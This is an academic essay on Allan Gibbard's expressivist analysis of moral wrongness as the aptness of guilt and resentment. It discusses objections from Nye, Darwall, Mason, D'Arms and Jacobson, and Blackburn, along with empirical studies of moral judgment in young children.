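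Darwall can also explain why wrongness bears on a choice that someone has yet to make. He argues that we can't coherently blame a person while accepting that she had sufficient reason to do what she did. So if people would be to blame for doing an act without an excuse, there must be conclusive reason not to do it. Mason agrees with Darwall that wrongness should be explained by blame, but he thinks this supports only the claim that we always have *strong* reasons not to do wrong. He criticizes the argument from blame to conclusive reasons in *Wrongness, Blameworthiness, and Overridingness* (2024). So Darwall's argument, like Nye's, is open to dispute. But even if neither shows that the reasons are conclusive, Nye can still explain how the judgment moves people, because the motive is part of the feeling.

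Darwall's view is strong because it makes wrongness a matter between people. In Mason's example, Carl doesn't keep in touch with his friend Bianca. Her resentment and his guilt may be apt, but an outsider's indignation would be out of place, and so would the claim that Carl has done something morally wrong. An account that ties wrongness to blame from anyone, not just the victim, can explain this. This is harder for Nye to explain. Perhaps Carl should have felt that he had to call Bianca, in which case Nye must say that it was wrong not to. Nye could answer that the feeling would have been apt but not required, or that Carl did do wrong in a small way. Neither answer is absurd, but the example does suggest that wrongness has something to do with what third parties can blame us for. Gibbard describes Nye's feeling of obligation as a way of holding *oneself* accountable in advance, and admits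 that this leaves open how the feeling is connected with other people's resentment.

Another advantage of the older analysis is that it explains why it seems incoherent to say that someone should feel guilty about an act she had no reason to feel obligated to avoid. If wrongness is defined by blame, a blameworthy act is just a wrong act without an excuse. Nye explains wrongness with one feeling and blame with others, so he has to say why guilt is never apt unless a feeling of obligation was apt first. He suggests that for evolutionary reasons our ancestors accepted norms that prescribed guilt and anger only for acts that people were also supposed to feel obligated to avoid. Our concepts of these feelings then formed around that pattern, so a feeling that didn't fit it wouldn't count as guilt. This may be true, but it takes a lot of speculative history to explain something that follows directly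 from the older analysis.

### The daughter and the group

Gibbard ends his discussion of Nye and Darwall with a case he can't resolve. Suppose you can save a group of people only by sacrificing your own daughter, and that doing so is right, though heroic. You save her instead. Gibbard thinks you should have felt obligated not to save her. But he also thinks you ought not to feel guilty afterwards, if giving her up is more than anyone could demand. He says he is puzzled why.

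Nye's analyses allow Gibbard to say that saving your daughter was wrong but that you are not to blame. The mourner also acted wrongly without being to blame, but his grief had overwhelmed him, whereas you may have acted calmly, knowing exactly what you were doing, with nobody forcing you. Calling your love for your daughter an excuse would not explain why you are not to blame.

On Darwall's analysis, if you are not to blame and have no excuse, then saving the daughter wasn't wrong. He treats his own example of a very great sacrifice similarly. If the woman is free to decline, the size of the sacrifice justifies her refusal rather than merely excusing it. Applying this to the daughter removes the puzzle, but it contradicts Gibbard's assumption that you were required to give her up.

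Nye could reach the same conclusion, because he thinks that a feeling of obligation can be apt without being required. If someone gives his life to save a younger stranger, it makes sense for him to feel obligated to do it, although it would not have been wrong to refuse. Perhaps it would likewise make sense for you to feel obligated to give up your daughter, but you aren't required to feel it. This seems the most natural view, because if neither you nor anyone else has cause to hold it against you that you saved her, it is hard to see in what sense you had to let her die.

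Gibbard tentatively suggests that we have to be stricter with ourselves in advance than in retrospect. That may be a sensible policy, since strictness beforehand can still change what we do. But a feeling isn't apt just because it would be useful, so the suggestion needs further support.

### What is left of the 1990 account

For Gibbard, whether someone is to blame still depends on whether guilt and resentment are apt. He thinks they are apt by default when someone does wrong, that is, does something they should have felt obligated not to do. He also keeps Darwall's accounts of other moral notions, but bases them on feelings of obligation instead of blame. Darwall holds, for example, that a moral reason is a fact that tends to make an act obligatory. If I promise to bring you a book and you tell me you no longer want it, my promise is no longer any reason to bring it.

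Wrongness still depends on a feeling. Nye imagines someone who applies the words "morally wrong" to all the acts we would call wrong, but doesn't think this has any bearing on what people should feel obligated to do, and has no tendency to feel obligated herself. He says she doesn't really mean *wrong*. If she instead applied the words to everything we think permissible, we could still understand her, provided she thought it apt to feel obligated not to do those things. His example doesn't settle what to say about someone who thinks the feeling is apt but can't have it, so replacing guilt with a guilt-tinged aversion doesn't make the account any easier to apply to an agent that feels neither.

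## Can guilt and resentment be picked out without already using the idea of wrongness?

Gibbard explains wrongness by guilt and resentment in 1990, and later by the guilt-tinged feeling of obligation. Many philosophers think that such feelings contain a moral belief. According to this view, judgmentalism, a woman who feels guilty about reading her brother's diary believes that she did wrong, and without that belief her feeling would only be regret or embarrassment. If so, Gibbard seems to be explaining wrongness by itself:

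1. To judge an act wrong is to judge that guilt and resentment over it are apt.
2. Guilt includes the belief that one did wrong, and resentment includes the belief that someone else did.
3. So we can't say what guilt and resentment are without using the concept of wrongness.
4. We can't explain a concept by using that same concept.
5. So premise 1, even if it is true, doesn't explain what it is to judge an act wrong.

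According to Gibbard, to think that reading the diary was wrong is to think guilt apt. But if guilt is pain at having done wrong, then to think the act wrong is to think it apt to be pained at having done wrong, which doesn't explain "wrong" to someone who doesn't already know what it means. The later account faces the same problem if feeling obligated not to read the diary includes the belief that reading it would be wrong.

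Mason describes a tighter circle. Many philosophers of emotion think that a feeling is apt when it represents its object accurately. If guilt represents an act as wrong, then "guilt is apt" just means that the act was wrong. Gibbard can reject this version because he thinks that judging a feeling apt is accepting norms that permit it, not believing that it is accurate. But he still has to say which feeling the norms permit, so the numbered argument stands.

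He can't leave the feeling unspecified, because nothing else in the theory makes a norm a moral one. Harold (2008) points out in *Can Expressivists Tell the Difference Between Beauty and Moral Goodness?* that someone who believes in moral and aesthetic properties can say that judgments of goodness and of beauty are about different properties. Expressivists have to find the difference in the attitudes people express.

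### A dilemma

D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have raised this problem for Gibbard in a series of articles, including *Expressivism, Morality, and the Emotions* (1994). As Harold sums up their argument, if Gibbard defines guilt without mentioning a moral attitude, he can't rule out that someone might think an act right but guilt over it apt. The theory is circular if guilt includes a moral belief, but otherwise people may think guilt apt for reasons unrelated to morality. A soldier who survived an attack that killed his friends might think it apt to feel guilty, and think less of himself if he didn't, without believing that he did anything wrong.

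Under the 1990 formula, the soldier did no wrong, like the blameless driver, because nobody has cause to resent him. Carl, who neglected his friend Bianca, also did no wrong under this formula, because outsiders have no cause for anger. But the later definition uses only one feeling. If the soldier should have felt that he just couldn't leave his friends, even though leaving was the right thing to do, the definition has no second condition to show that he did no wrong.

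Harold thinks these objections are serious enough to try to distinguish moral attitudes without relying on emotions. He suggests that moral attitudes, unlike aesthetic ones, should yield to a person's higher-order disapproval, meaning disapproval of their own attitude. In his example, Adam condemns all torture, but he also disapproves of condemning a practice absolutely if it sometimes has better consequences than the alternatives. If he becomes convinced that torture sometimes does, he should give up his absolute condemnation. Betty prefers the poet Ogilby to Milton. She reads Hume on taste, finds that the experts all rank Milton higher, and comes to disapprove of her preference, but she doesn't have to give it up.

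Harold's test may distinguish the moral from the aesthetic, but Gibbard also has to distinguish the wrong from the merely foolish. Someone who thinks it silly to go out without a coat, and then decides that this opinion rests on a bad standard of prudence, should presumably drop it, just as Adam should drop his. So Harold's test would count the opinion about the coat as moral. Guilt does separate the wrong from the foolish, if we can say what guilt is.

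### The broken lamp

The usual evidence against premise 2 is recalcitrant emotions, which persist although the person judges them not apt. In an example of Nye's, he has knocked over and broken a friend's lamp. He was as careful as anyone could ask and thinks he did nothing wrong. He feels guilty anyway, and thinks his guilt makes no sense.

A judgmentalist has to say that Nye believes both that he did wrong and that he didn't. People do sometimes have contradictory beliefs, but Nye argues that his would show in other ways, such as an inclination to condemn other people who had similar accidents, or uncertainty about whether he deserved reproach. He could feel guilty about the lamp without any of this. D'Arms and Jacobson make the same point in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion* (2003) about people who are afraid of flying. These people typically know that the drive to the airport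 is more dangerous. They don't worry when their friends fly, and they don't buy insurance when they have to fly themselves. Little besides the fear itself suggests that they believe flying is dangerous.

Some philosophers therefore hold that guilt involves only an appearance of wrongdoing. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and Nye's act might likewise seem wrong to him although he knows it wasn't. Portmore's *Deserving to Suffer* allows for this by defining guilt as the unpleasant experience of appreciating one's "apparent culpability" for having done wrong.

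Nye agrees that there are moral appearances, which he calls intuitions. They come quickly, we can't reason ourselves into them, and in an argument they count as evidence until somebody explains them away. But he denies that guilt about the lamp has to involve one. The person who feels guilty might not seem to himself to deserve reproach, and he might see no burden of proof on those who say he did nothing wrong. A defender of the appearance view could reply that the guilt itself is the appearance. But if this appearance never inclines him to believe anything, it is hard to see what calling it an appearance of *wrongness* adds to saying that he feels guilty.

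Nye has a good case against the claim that guilt always includes a moral belief. But premise 3 could be true even if premise 2 is false. After an amputation, people can feel pain in a foot they no longer have, and we still need the idea of a foot to say what kind of pain it is. Guilt about the lamp might similarly count as guilt only because it resembles what people feel when they do think they have done wrong. To answer this, Gibbard needs another way to identify the feeling of guilt.

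### What is the belief supposed to be?

Before giving his own answer, Gibbard writes in 1990 that anyone who says anger includes a judgment of moral transgression has to explain that judgment. The explanation can't mention guilt or anger, or it will be circular too. Nye's varied list of things that people have thought wrong suggests that describing the acts themselves won't explain the judgment either. If so, it makes sense to reverse the order and explain the judgment by the feeling.

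This is a good challenge to someone who offers a rival definition, but a judgmentalist can decline to define wrongness, or say that wrongness and guilt have to be explained together. John McDowell and David Wiggins take a view of this kind about value in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their comparison of value with colour. On one account, to experience a thing as red is to experience it as the kind of thing that looks red to normal people. The explanation uses the word "red", but we still learn something about how the colour depends on human eyesight. Wrongness might depend on guilt in the same way, except that a wrong act merits guilt and doesn't merely tend to cause it.

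Gibbard can't easily accept this circle. An expressivist has to identify the state of mind a moral word expresses without using that word, and Gibbard accepts this requirement in his *Reply to Commentators*. If guilt contained the belief that one did wrong, his explanation of that belief would contain the belief itself. His question shows that the judgmentalist has something left to explain, but Gibbard still has to give his own account of guilt.

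### Guilt as the answer to anger

One of Gibbard's 1990 proposals is that anger and guilt are evolved syndromes. In medicine, a syndrome is a group of symptoms that regularly occur together, and doctors can recognize it before they understand it. An emotion similarly combines typical causes, a typical expression and tendencies to act in certain ways. Anger typically arises when someone injures or thwarts us. It shows in the face and voice, and makes us inclined to retaliate. Guilt is the response that tends to placate anger. The guilty person looks down, admits what he did, apologizes and tries to repair the harm. This description doesn't mention wrongness, and it fits Gibbard's conjecture about how moral discussion evolved.

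The description covers too much, because an employee who grovels before a shouting manager may placate him while feeling only fear. We could add that guilt moves people to make amends even when nobody is angry or will ever find out, but then we have to say what making amends is. Mason draws on Gibbard's book for the answer that making amends repairs relationships so that people have little conflict and can cooperate to their mutual advantage. This answer uses no moral terms, but it is too narrow. People can be indignant about damage to the natural world, and want the person responsible to make amends, even if nobody's relationships have suffered. Mason suggests that in such cases making amends could mean undoing the damage as far as possible.

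It is also uncertain whether guilt is a single evolved syndrome. The philosopher Paul Griffiths recognizes a small set of evolved emotional responses, which iCog's *the cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions* lists as surprise, fear, anger, disgust, sadness and joy. Guilt isn't among them. D'Arms and Jacobson include guilt in their list of "natural emotions", which they think occur in all cultures, but they leave out resentment and indignation, which they regard as forms of anger that involve moral concepts. Anger is on both lists, so Gibbard can avoid the moral concepts in resentment by using plain anger instead. But plain anger is often apt when nobody has done wrong, so he would have to rely more on guilt to distinguish moral judgments from others, and the two lists disagree about guilt.

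In *Gibbard's expressivism*, Clavien (2009) tests Gibbard's psychology against empirical data and theories, and concludes that they cast doubt on his reduction of morality to anger and guilt. How much this damages the theory depends on the kind of evidence. Gibbard can accept that people often condemn an act because it disgusts them, since his formula is about which feelings they judge apt, not which feelings lead them to judge. It would be a problem for the formula if people sincerely called an act wrong while thinking that disgust was apt and that guilt and anger were not.

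Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, raises a different doubt in her comments on D'Arms and Jacobson. They describe anger as an appraisal of something as an offence, and want to establish this before any ethical argument begins. Yao asks why anger should be about offences rather than, say, wrongdoing, being obstructed by someone, or being in someone's power. She argues that choosing between these requires deciding which kinds of anger are apt, and that this is already an ethical question. I think this objection is less of a problem for Gibbard than for D'Arms and Jacobson. He doesn't need to settle what anger is properly about before asking when it is apt, since that is a matter for the norms people accept. He only needs to say which feeling those norms are about.

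### Identifying a feeling by its norms

Gibbard also considers identifying feelings through the norms that govern them. Suppose a community's norms permit a person to have a certain painful feeling about his own acts whenever they permit others to be angry at him. Once he has shown this feeling and made amends, the norms require the others to stop being angry. On this approach, the feeling is guilt, even if its causes and quality vary from one society to another. Yao mentions a form of guilt mixed with fear that perhaps only people raised under the influence of Judaism and Christianity characteristically feel. This could still count as guilt on Gibbard's approach, though it would be awkward for a theory on which guilt is the same evolved syndrome everywhere.

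Identifying guilt by the norms for guilt need not be circular. Chess players identify the bishop by rules that mention the bishop. They can do this because we can state all the rules at once, with an arbitrary name for each piece, and then say that the bishop is whichever piece moves in that way. We can treat guilt similarly if the norms connect it with anger, apology and repair, and none of them is "feel guilty when you have done wrong". In the lamp case, Nye's feeling would count as guilt because it is the feeling that these norms are about, although they don't permit it on this occasion.

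If norms identify guilt, people can't disagree about all of those norms and still be talking about guilt, just as a player who moves the bishop along the ranks isn't defending an unusual view of bishops. But people do have very unusual views of guilt. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, as Mason quotes him, holds that guilt is not warranted in people who have adequate motivation to act morally without it. Harman rejects norms that most of us accept, yet he clearly means the same feeling. So the norms that identify guilt must be the ones that prevail in a community, whether or not the speaker accepts them. They must also be very general. If they included a norm against stealing or cloning, people who disagree about these things couldn't share a concept of guilt.

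Clavien thinks that empirical findings also cast doubt on Gibbard's theory of normative governance. If norms have little influence on what people feel, we can't identify a feeling as the one that certain norms control. We could still identify it as the one people *apply* the norms to when they excuse someone or tell him he ought to be ashamed of himself for feeling no guilt. But then we have to know which feeling they are talking about, and for that we may need the evolved syndrome after all.

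### Amends without wrongness

Mason argues that guilt and resentment can't include the belief that an act was morally wrong, because they are often apt responses to lapses that aren't morally wrong, such as Carl's neglect of Bianca. Indignation, on his view, is the same response felt on someone else's behalf, so it doesn't need that belief either. He distinguishes these feelings from other kinds of distress by their aims. Resentment and indignation aim to get the offender to feel guilty and make amends, and guilt aims to make amends.

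Whether the account is circular depends on what making amends is. For Mason, it means repairing certain harms. Suppose a driver scratches a parked car and leaves. Besides damaging the car, he has sent the message that its owner, or the standard he violated, doesn't matter, and other people may trust him less. He can pay for the damage, and he can apologize to withdraw the message and begin to restore trust. To want him to make amends, the owner has to think that he treated her as unimportant. That thought is evaluative, but it isn't the thought that he acted wrongly, so the account isn't circular.

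D'Arms and Jacobson have a general objection to accounts of this kind. If we know what evaluative thought a feeling contains, we should be able to define the corresponding concept by that thought alone. For example, if contempt represents someone as ranking low by an important standard, perhaps "contemptible" just means ranking low by such a standard. Mason replies that whether a feeling is apt depends on what it moves us to do as well as on what it represents. In his example, Tony's fear correctly represents something as mildly dangerous, but it isn't apt, because he can think of nothing else and is desperate to get away. So to judge contempt apt is partly to endorse keeping one's distance from the person, and to judge guilt apt is partly to endorse making amends.

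But then we might define a wrong act as one that sends a threatening message and for which the person should make amends, without mentioning guilt. Mason answers that guilt is part of what makes amends work. If the driver pays for the scratch with a shrug, the owner still has reason to think that he doesn't care about her. A painful feeling would show that he does. This seems right about most apologies, but it doesn't quite show that the feeling has to be guilt, or even that there has to be a painful feeling. If the driver took care never to do such a thing again and convinced the owner that she mattered to him, she might have all the reassurance she wanted.

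### A human syndrome or a role

Both of Gibbard's proposals can avoid the circle, but they have different consequences for who can feel guilty. If guilt is an evolved human syndrome, only humans can have it, except perhaps for animals that inherited it from the same ancestors. Similarly, a disease with all the symptoms of measles isn't measles if a different virus causes it. But if guilt is whatever plays a certain role, its origin doesn't matter. Octopuses and humans evolved their eyes separately, but both organs are eyes because they play the same role. A machine, or a creature with a very different history, could then have guilt if one of its states played the role that guilt plays in us.

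How hard this would be depends on how we describe the role. Placating anger is easy, as the frightened employee shows. Mason's description is harder to meet, because the guilty person has to care about the standard he violated and be pained at having violated it. An agent that repaired the damage and never repeated the act, but felt nothing, would still lack guilt if the pain is essential, but might have everything the role requires if it isn't.

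The choice also affects what Gibbard's formula means. If guilt is a syndrome, people who call an act wrong express a view about when a particular human feeling is apt. If it is a role, their view is about whatever state plays that role in the agent they are judging, and this state could be unlike anything they have felt.

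## What makes guilt apt and not merely useful?

Suppose a man is in prison for a robbery he didn't commit. The parole board releases only prisoners who feel guilty about their crimes, and its members can always tell when someone is pretending. The man has an excellent reason to feel guilty about the robbery. A threat could give him a similar reason, and so could the prospect of relief. A father whose son died in an accident that nobody could have prevented might find guilt easier to bear than the thought that it was chance. None of this shows that the prisoner or the father did anything wrong. But if "guilt is apt" only meant that there is good reason to feel guilty, Gibbard's formula would go a long way towards convicting them both. (The 1990 version also requires resentment to be apt, but somebody could offer a bribe for that too.)

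Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, call this the problem of the wrong kind of reasons. It arises for every theory that explains a value by the attitude it merits, including, they say, Gibbard's. In an example they take from the philosopher Roger Crisp, an evil demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. You would be foolish not to prefer it if you could, but the mud is still worthless.

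Few people would think that the demon's threat makes the mud any better, but it is easier to mistake moral reasons for or against a feeling for reasons bearing on whether it fits. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that a feeling doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to have it. In Scarantino's (2016) interview with him, *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, D'Arms gave the example of a cutting joke at a friend's expense. You may think that a good friend would be angry and not amused, but that doesn't make the joke any less funny. Similarly, it may be better not to get angry, but it doesn't follow that nobody has wronged you.

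The same distinction helps with the blameless driver who hits a child. Olson (2023), in a review of D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism*, reports their view that the driver's guilt is admirable but not fitting. If they are right, people who say it is all right for him to feel guilty may approve of him for feeling it without thinking that his guilt is apt. Gibbard would then have less reason to worry that his formula, read permissively, counts the driver's guilt as apt.

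But D'Arms and Jacobson also think that guilt can be fitting when the act was right. In Greek myth, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet can succeed at Troy. Even if he ought to have done it, they say, he betrayed her, and guilt fits the betrayal. Olson, defending the link between guilt and wrongness, replies that the killing was wrong to some extent and guilt is apt to that extent, but that all things considered the killing was not wrong and guilt is not apt. This preserves the link, but it is odd to tell a man who has killed his daughter that, all things considered, guilt is out of place.

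### Reasons to feel and reasons to want to feel

Nye reports that Gibbard's answer in 1990 was that threats and bribes are only reasons to want to have a feeling, not reasons to feel it. The prisoner has reason to want to feel guilty, and perhaps to try, but no reason to feel guilty. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that we still need to know what makes something a reason for guilt rather than a reason for wanting it. If a reason for guilt is one that bears on whether the act was wrong, Gibbard is again explaining wrongness in terms of itself.

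The British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished reasons that come from facts about an attitude's object from reasons that come from facts about having the attitude. This works for the prisoner, since the board's policy concerns how guilt would benefit him, not what he did. But Nye has a counterexample. A Greek god has a harmless love affair, and if he found you angry about it, he would feel so worthless that he would end world poverty. That disposition is a fact about the god, who is the object of your anger, and it gives you a reason to be angry with him, but it doesn't make him blameworthy.

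Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that a reason of the right kind must also be what the attitude is about. You would be angry with the god for his love affair, not for his readiness to end poverty, so his readiness is a reason of the wrong kind. Nye changes the story so that the god will act only if you are angry with him *for* being so ready to respond to anger. The reason is now also what the anger is about, but the god is still not to blame. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen end by doubting that anyone can solve the problem in general.

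Gibbard can instead compare two states of mind, without sorting reasons by their content. In the solution Nye sets out, someone who judges guilt apt accepts norms for feeling guilty, while someone who judges it useful accepts norms for wanting or trying to feel guilty. These states have different effects. If the prisoner became convinced that he had committed the robbery after all, he might start to feel guilty without trying to. Learning about the parole board wouldn't have this effect. He would have to work on himself, perhaps by dwelling on the victim until he half believed that he was the robber.

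This approach also helps with disputed cases. D'Arms and Jacobson describe Ben, who is ashamed that his parents were impoverished immigrants, and Beth, who tells him that he can't help who his parents are. They think her reason is of the wrong kind. Yao disagrees, because Beth may think that people's self-esteem should depend only on what they are responsible for. If so, she is telling Ben that his shame is mistaken. On Gibbard's account, Beth's reason is of the right kind if she accepts a norm against shame over what a person can't help, even if the norm is a bad one. It is of the wrong kind if she only thinks that Ben would be a more grateful son without the shame.

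Nye shows, however, that the difference can't just be that judgments of aptness affect feelings directly. In his example, Bill has taken Scott's lunch money. Scott already thinks that anger would be justified, but he only feels hurt. Then he asks himself what kind of wimp he is, and the thought makes him angry at once, without any effort. But even if it would be cowardly not to be angry, that doesn't show that Bill is to blame. Nye finds further signs of a judgment of aptness. For instance, someone who judges a feeling rationally required but can't summon it feels deficient, as if he weren't up to the demands of reason. But Nye suspects that a clever enough neurosurgeon could give a judgment of usefulness all the same effects. So the solution works only if norm acceptance is a distinct psychological state, and not just a label for whatever has these effects.

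### Long hair and bullying

Blackburn doubts that we need such a state. Like Gibbard, he is an expressivist who wants to explain normative thought without appealing to anything outside nature. He thinks that ordinary desires and feelings, together with social pressures, are enough to explain it, and he draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume for support. His test case is Gibbard's disapproval of long hair on men, which Gibbard felt even though he judged that there was nothing wrong with men having long hair.

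On the simplest account of this kind, to judge a feeling unwarranted is to want not to have it. When Gibbard judged his dislike of long hair unwarranted, he disliked long hair and wanted not to. Blackburn rejects this account because someone can make such a judgment without the desire, as Satan does when he knows that what he pursues is evil but doesn't want to change. An example of Gibbard's shows that a person can also want to lose a feeling he thinks is warranted. Someone feels outrage over bullying that he can't prevent. His outrage only depresses him, so he may well want to be rid of it, but he still thinks that bullying deserves outrage.

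Blackburn therefore looks at pride and shame. The man may wish he cared less about the bullying, but he isn't ashamed of caring. If his daughter told him she used to feel outrage too, but had stopped caring because it did no good, he might be a little less proud of her. Blackburn explains such reactions by the spectators people carry in their heads, an idea he takes from Adam Smith. If a rival gets something I had hoped for, I may resent it. But if I am half aware that an impartial spectator would see no injustice, my resentment becomes "a social orphan", because I can't expect anyone to be indignant on my behalf.

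People check many of their other reactions too. Someone who sees a cloth as brown under a sodium lamp may wonder whether it really is brown. A mother who enjoyed a play may suspect that it was boring and that she was interested only because her daughter was in it. Blackburn thinks such caution is practical, because other people rely on what we tell them and trust us less if it misleads them. We therefore look for what Hume called a common point of view, from which we set aside our own interests and peculiarities. The right reasons for a verdict are the features we can cite in this common pursuit. We can cite a woman's cheerfulness as a reason to admire her as a mother, but not a tyrant's reward for everyone who does, because the reward doesn't point to anything useful or agreeable about her.

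### Gibbard's reply

Gibbard admires these explanations but thinks that each either assumes the idea of aptness or misses it. The appeal to shame misses it, because thinking a feeling unwarranted doesn't by definition involve being ashamed of it. Nye could think his guilt about the lamp made no sense without being at all ashamed of it. Imagining what impartial spectators would feel is a good way to work out whether a feeling is warranted, but it isn't true by definition that whatever they would feel is warranted. Blackburn also writes of feelings that a person can defend. But we can defend a feeling as generous or engaging, which is different from defending it as warranted. If we have to defend it as warranted, the explanation assumes the idea it was meant to explain.

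On the common point of view, Gibbard points out that people can put forward specious reasons, so Blackburn must mean reasons that help them get right what is warranted. The bullying example supports Gibbard. Anyone can say "Outrage does no good and only depresses us", whatever their interests or peculiarities, so this reason seems to pass Blackburn's test. Blackburn could reply, as he does about the tyrant, that the reason doesn't point to any feature of the bullying. But this reply is close to Parfit's distinction, which faces the problem of the god who would end world poverty.

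Blackburn handles the example of long hair better. He says that someone who condemns it probably assumes that long-haired men have hidden vices, and is probably mistaken. We can correct that kind of mistake without any special notion of warrant. But a person could disapprove of the hair itself, without expecting any vices, and still ask whether his disapproval was warranted. Imagining what spectators would think won't always help him answer, either. Blackburn says that censorious attitudes were more common when he and Gibbard were young, so the people around Gibbard might well have told him he was right to disapprove. Gibbard would have needed to imagine spectators without prejudice, and it is hard to say which attitudes are prejudices without saying which are unwarranted.

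Gibbard and Blackburn also want different things from an explanation. Gibbard wants to know what judging a feeling apt consists in. Blackburn wants to explain how social animals with ordinary desires would come to assess their feelings at all, which doesn't require a definition. Gibbard foresees that Blackburn might claim only to describe a cluster of properties that typically go with judgments of aptness, and he calls this legitimate. Gibbard himself defined acceptance by its typical effects, so he could hardly object to clusters as such, but he hopes to find a single kind of state that explains why the effects go together.

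### An empirical bet

Whether such a state exists is a question for psychology. Gibbard admits that special normative states are not part of standard psychology, so "reasonable bets may have to be against there being anything special" about the states his theory relies on. If strong evidence for them turns up, he says, it should satisfy Hume.

In his interview with Scarantino, D'Arms distinguishes controlling one's feelings for their usefulness from controlling them by one's values. You might laugh sincerely at your boss's joke, then later realize that it was feeble and be a bit disappointed in yourself, but also glad that your laughter pleased him. D'Arms said in 2016 that much of the research on controlling emotions was about usefulness, and he wanted to see more on how often people control them by their values and how well it works. If people regularly brought their feelings into line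 with their judgments of aptness when they had nothing to gain by it, that would support Gibbard's conjecture, though it wouldn't show that one kind of state was responsible.

Gibbard makes a second concession, about usefulness. He reads D'Arms and Jacobson as holding that usefulness has no bearing on what is fitting. He agrees that a useful feeling need not be apt, but he would like to find some connection, because otherwise it is unclear why the practice of assessing feelings is worth having. He thinks he has found a connection for belief. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that the ice will hold may walk across it. If her evidence supports only 50 per cent confidence, she is taking a risk that she wouldn't take if her confidence matched her evidence. Gibbard holds that the warranted degree of confidence is the one with the greatest "guidance value", roughly the one we can expect to guide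 her choices best. He doesn't know of any corresponding benefit that warranted feelings have.

Guilt isn't always apt when it would be useful for everyone to accept norms that permit it. Judging guilt by the usefulness of such norms gives the right result for the prisoner, since we would gain little from a general norm that permits guilt whenever a parole board rewards it. But a norm that made whole families feel guilty for one member's crime might prevent many crimes, and an innocent cousin's guilt still wouldn't be apt.

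D'Arms and Jacobson avoid this difficulty by excluding usefulness from what makes a feeling fitting, but then they need another account of fittingness. They argue that anger is sometimes fitting because the human concern with what people do, and why they do it, is deep and wide. It is deep because we could remove it only with great loss, if at all, and wide because it shows up in many of our other commitments. Olson objects that hostility to strangers may be deep and wide too. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies, but Olson asks why it could not also undermine anger and the desire to retaliate. He concludes that the nature of fittingness "remains obscure".

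### If there is no such state

Gibbard could probably accept several mechanisms in place of one, provided they had enough in common to distinguish accepting a norm for a feeling from wanting to have the feeling. It would be a bigger problem for his account if psychologists found only desires, habits and the fear of disapproval.

Even then, it could still be true that to call an act wrong is to judge certain feelings apt. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that explaining values in terms of fitting attitudes leaves open whether a judgment about reasons for an attitude describes a fact or expresses a recommendation. Nye likewise thinks such explanations are attractive whatever one's view of fittingness. But Gibbard would lose his explanation of what it is to judge a feeling apt, and therefore his way of distinguishing reasons for guilt from reasons for wanting guilt.

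Gibbard could leave aptness unexplained, as Ewing, Scanlon and Parfit do with similar notions. He says he may already count as a "warrant primitivist", because he doesn't define warrant in other terms. But he hopes to identify the concept by the part that judgments of warrant play in human psychology. If those judgments play no distinctive part, he has nothing to add to what these philosophers say, and he is left with the unexplained notion he set out to avoid.

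Gibbard's fallback is to follow Blackburn's approach, on which the innocent prisoner's judgment that guilt would be useful but not apt doesn't consist in any single state. He isn't ashamed of feeling no guilt, he expects that an impartial person who knew the facts wouldn't blame him, and he wouldn't tell anyone that he had done wrong except to get out. These things usually go together, but they needn't. If he began to feel ashamed of his lack of guilt, while still expecting no blame from anyone impartial, there might be no definite answer to whether he thought guilt was apt.

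## Do people who lack guilt still make moral judgments?

Small children, psychopathic offenders and people with certain brain injuries all seem to lack either guilt or the idea of guilt, and psychologists have asked members of each group what they think is wrong. Whether their answers count against Gibbard depends on what his account predicts. Three predictions are easy to confuse:

- **Feeling.** Someone who judges an act wrong feels guilt, or something like it, while judging.
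- **Capacity.** Someone who judges an act wrong is able to feel guilt, even if they feel none at the time.
- **Concept.** Someone who judges an act wrong has some idea of what guilt is and of when it is apt.

Gibbard rejects the feeling prediction, since on his view a guest can condemn the woman who took the child's slice without feeling anything. He isn't clearly committed to the capacity prediction, so it remains open whether an agent without guilt could in principle accept norms for it. But he does need the concept prediction, because a person who accepts a norm that permits guilt must be disposed to avow the norm, and nobody can do that without some idea of what guilt is.

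The feeling prediction has little support. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, an experimenter told children four stories, including one about stealing another child's chocolate and one about pushing a child off a swing. The children said the behaviour was not okay in 99 per cent of their answers. But when they imagined having done it themselves, 42 per cent of the feelings they expected were positive, such as "happy" or "good", and 40 per cent were negative. Nobody measured what the children felt as they answered, but it seems unlikely that they felt guilt every time they condemned the behaviour.

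Experiments that try to change people's moral judgments by changing their feelings have had little success either. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, describes one in which people hypnotized to feel disgust rated an act of bribery at 91 out of 100 for wrongness, against 79 for people who weren't disgusted, so both groups thought it was wrong. A meta-analysis of 51 such experiments by the psychologists Justin Landy and Geoff Goodwin found a very small average effect (d = 0.11), and none in the unpublished studies. These experiments concern disgust rather than guilt, but they give no reason to think that a moral judgment consists in a feeling.

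### Nichols's argument from young children

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues against the concept prediction. He points out that children distinguish moral rules from conventions at around age three, but don't understand guilt until several years later. If so, three-year-olds who say that hitting is wrong can't be judging that guilt is apt.

The first half of the argument relies on a task devised by the psychologist Elliot Turiel. An experimenter describes to a child a moral transgression, such as hitting another child, and a conventional one, such as wearing pyjamas to school. The child says how serious each is, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it or if another school had no rule against it. In 1981 Judith Smetana gave a version of this task, with pictures of ten transgressions, to 44 children aged between two and a half and nearly five. The children thought the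 moral transgressions were more serious and deserved more punishment, and were more likely to say that these would be wrong without a rule. In later work with Julie Braeges, she found that children made the distinction at about three and a half but not at about two.

The other half comes from studies of how children understand emotions. Paul Harris and colleagues (1987) named emotions to children and asked what might make someone feel that way. Five-year-olds gave good answers for happiness, sadness, fear and anger, but children generally couldn't do this for guilt until about seven.

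In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, Nichols concludes that contemporary theories like Gibbard's escape the objections to Ayer only by making moral judgment far too complex to be what people do every day. *Norms with feeling* offers a simpler account, in which people have rules, and some of the rules forbid things that upset them anyway, such as another person's suffering. On this account, a three-year-old who has a rule against hitting and dislikes seeing others cry can already treat hitting as more than a breach of convention.

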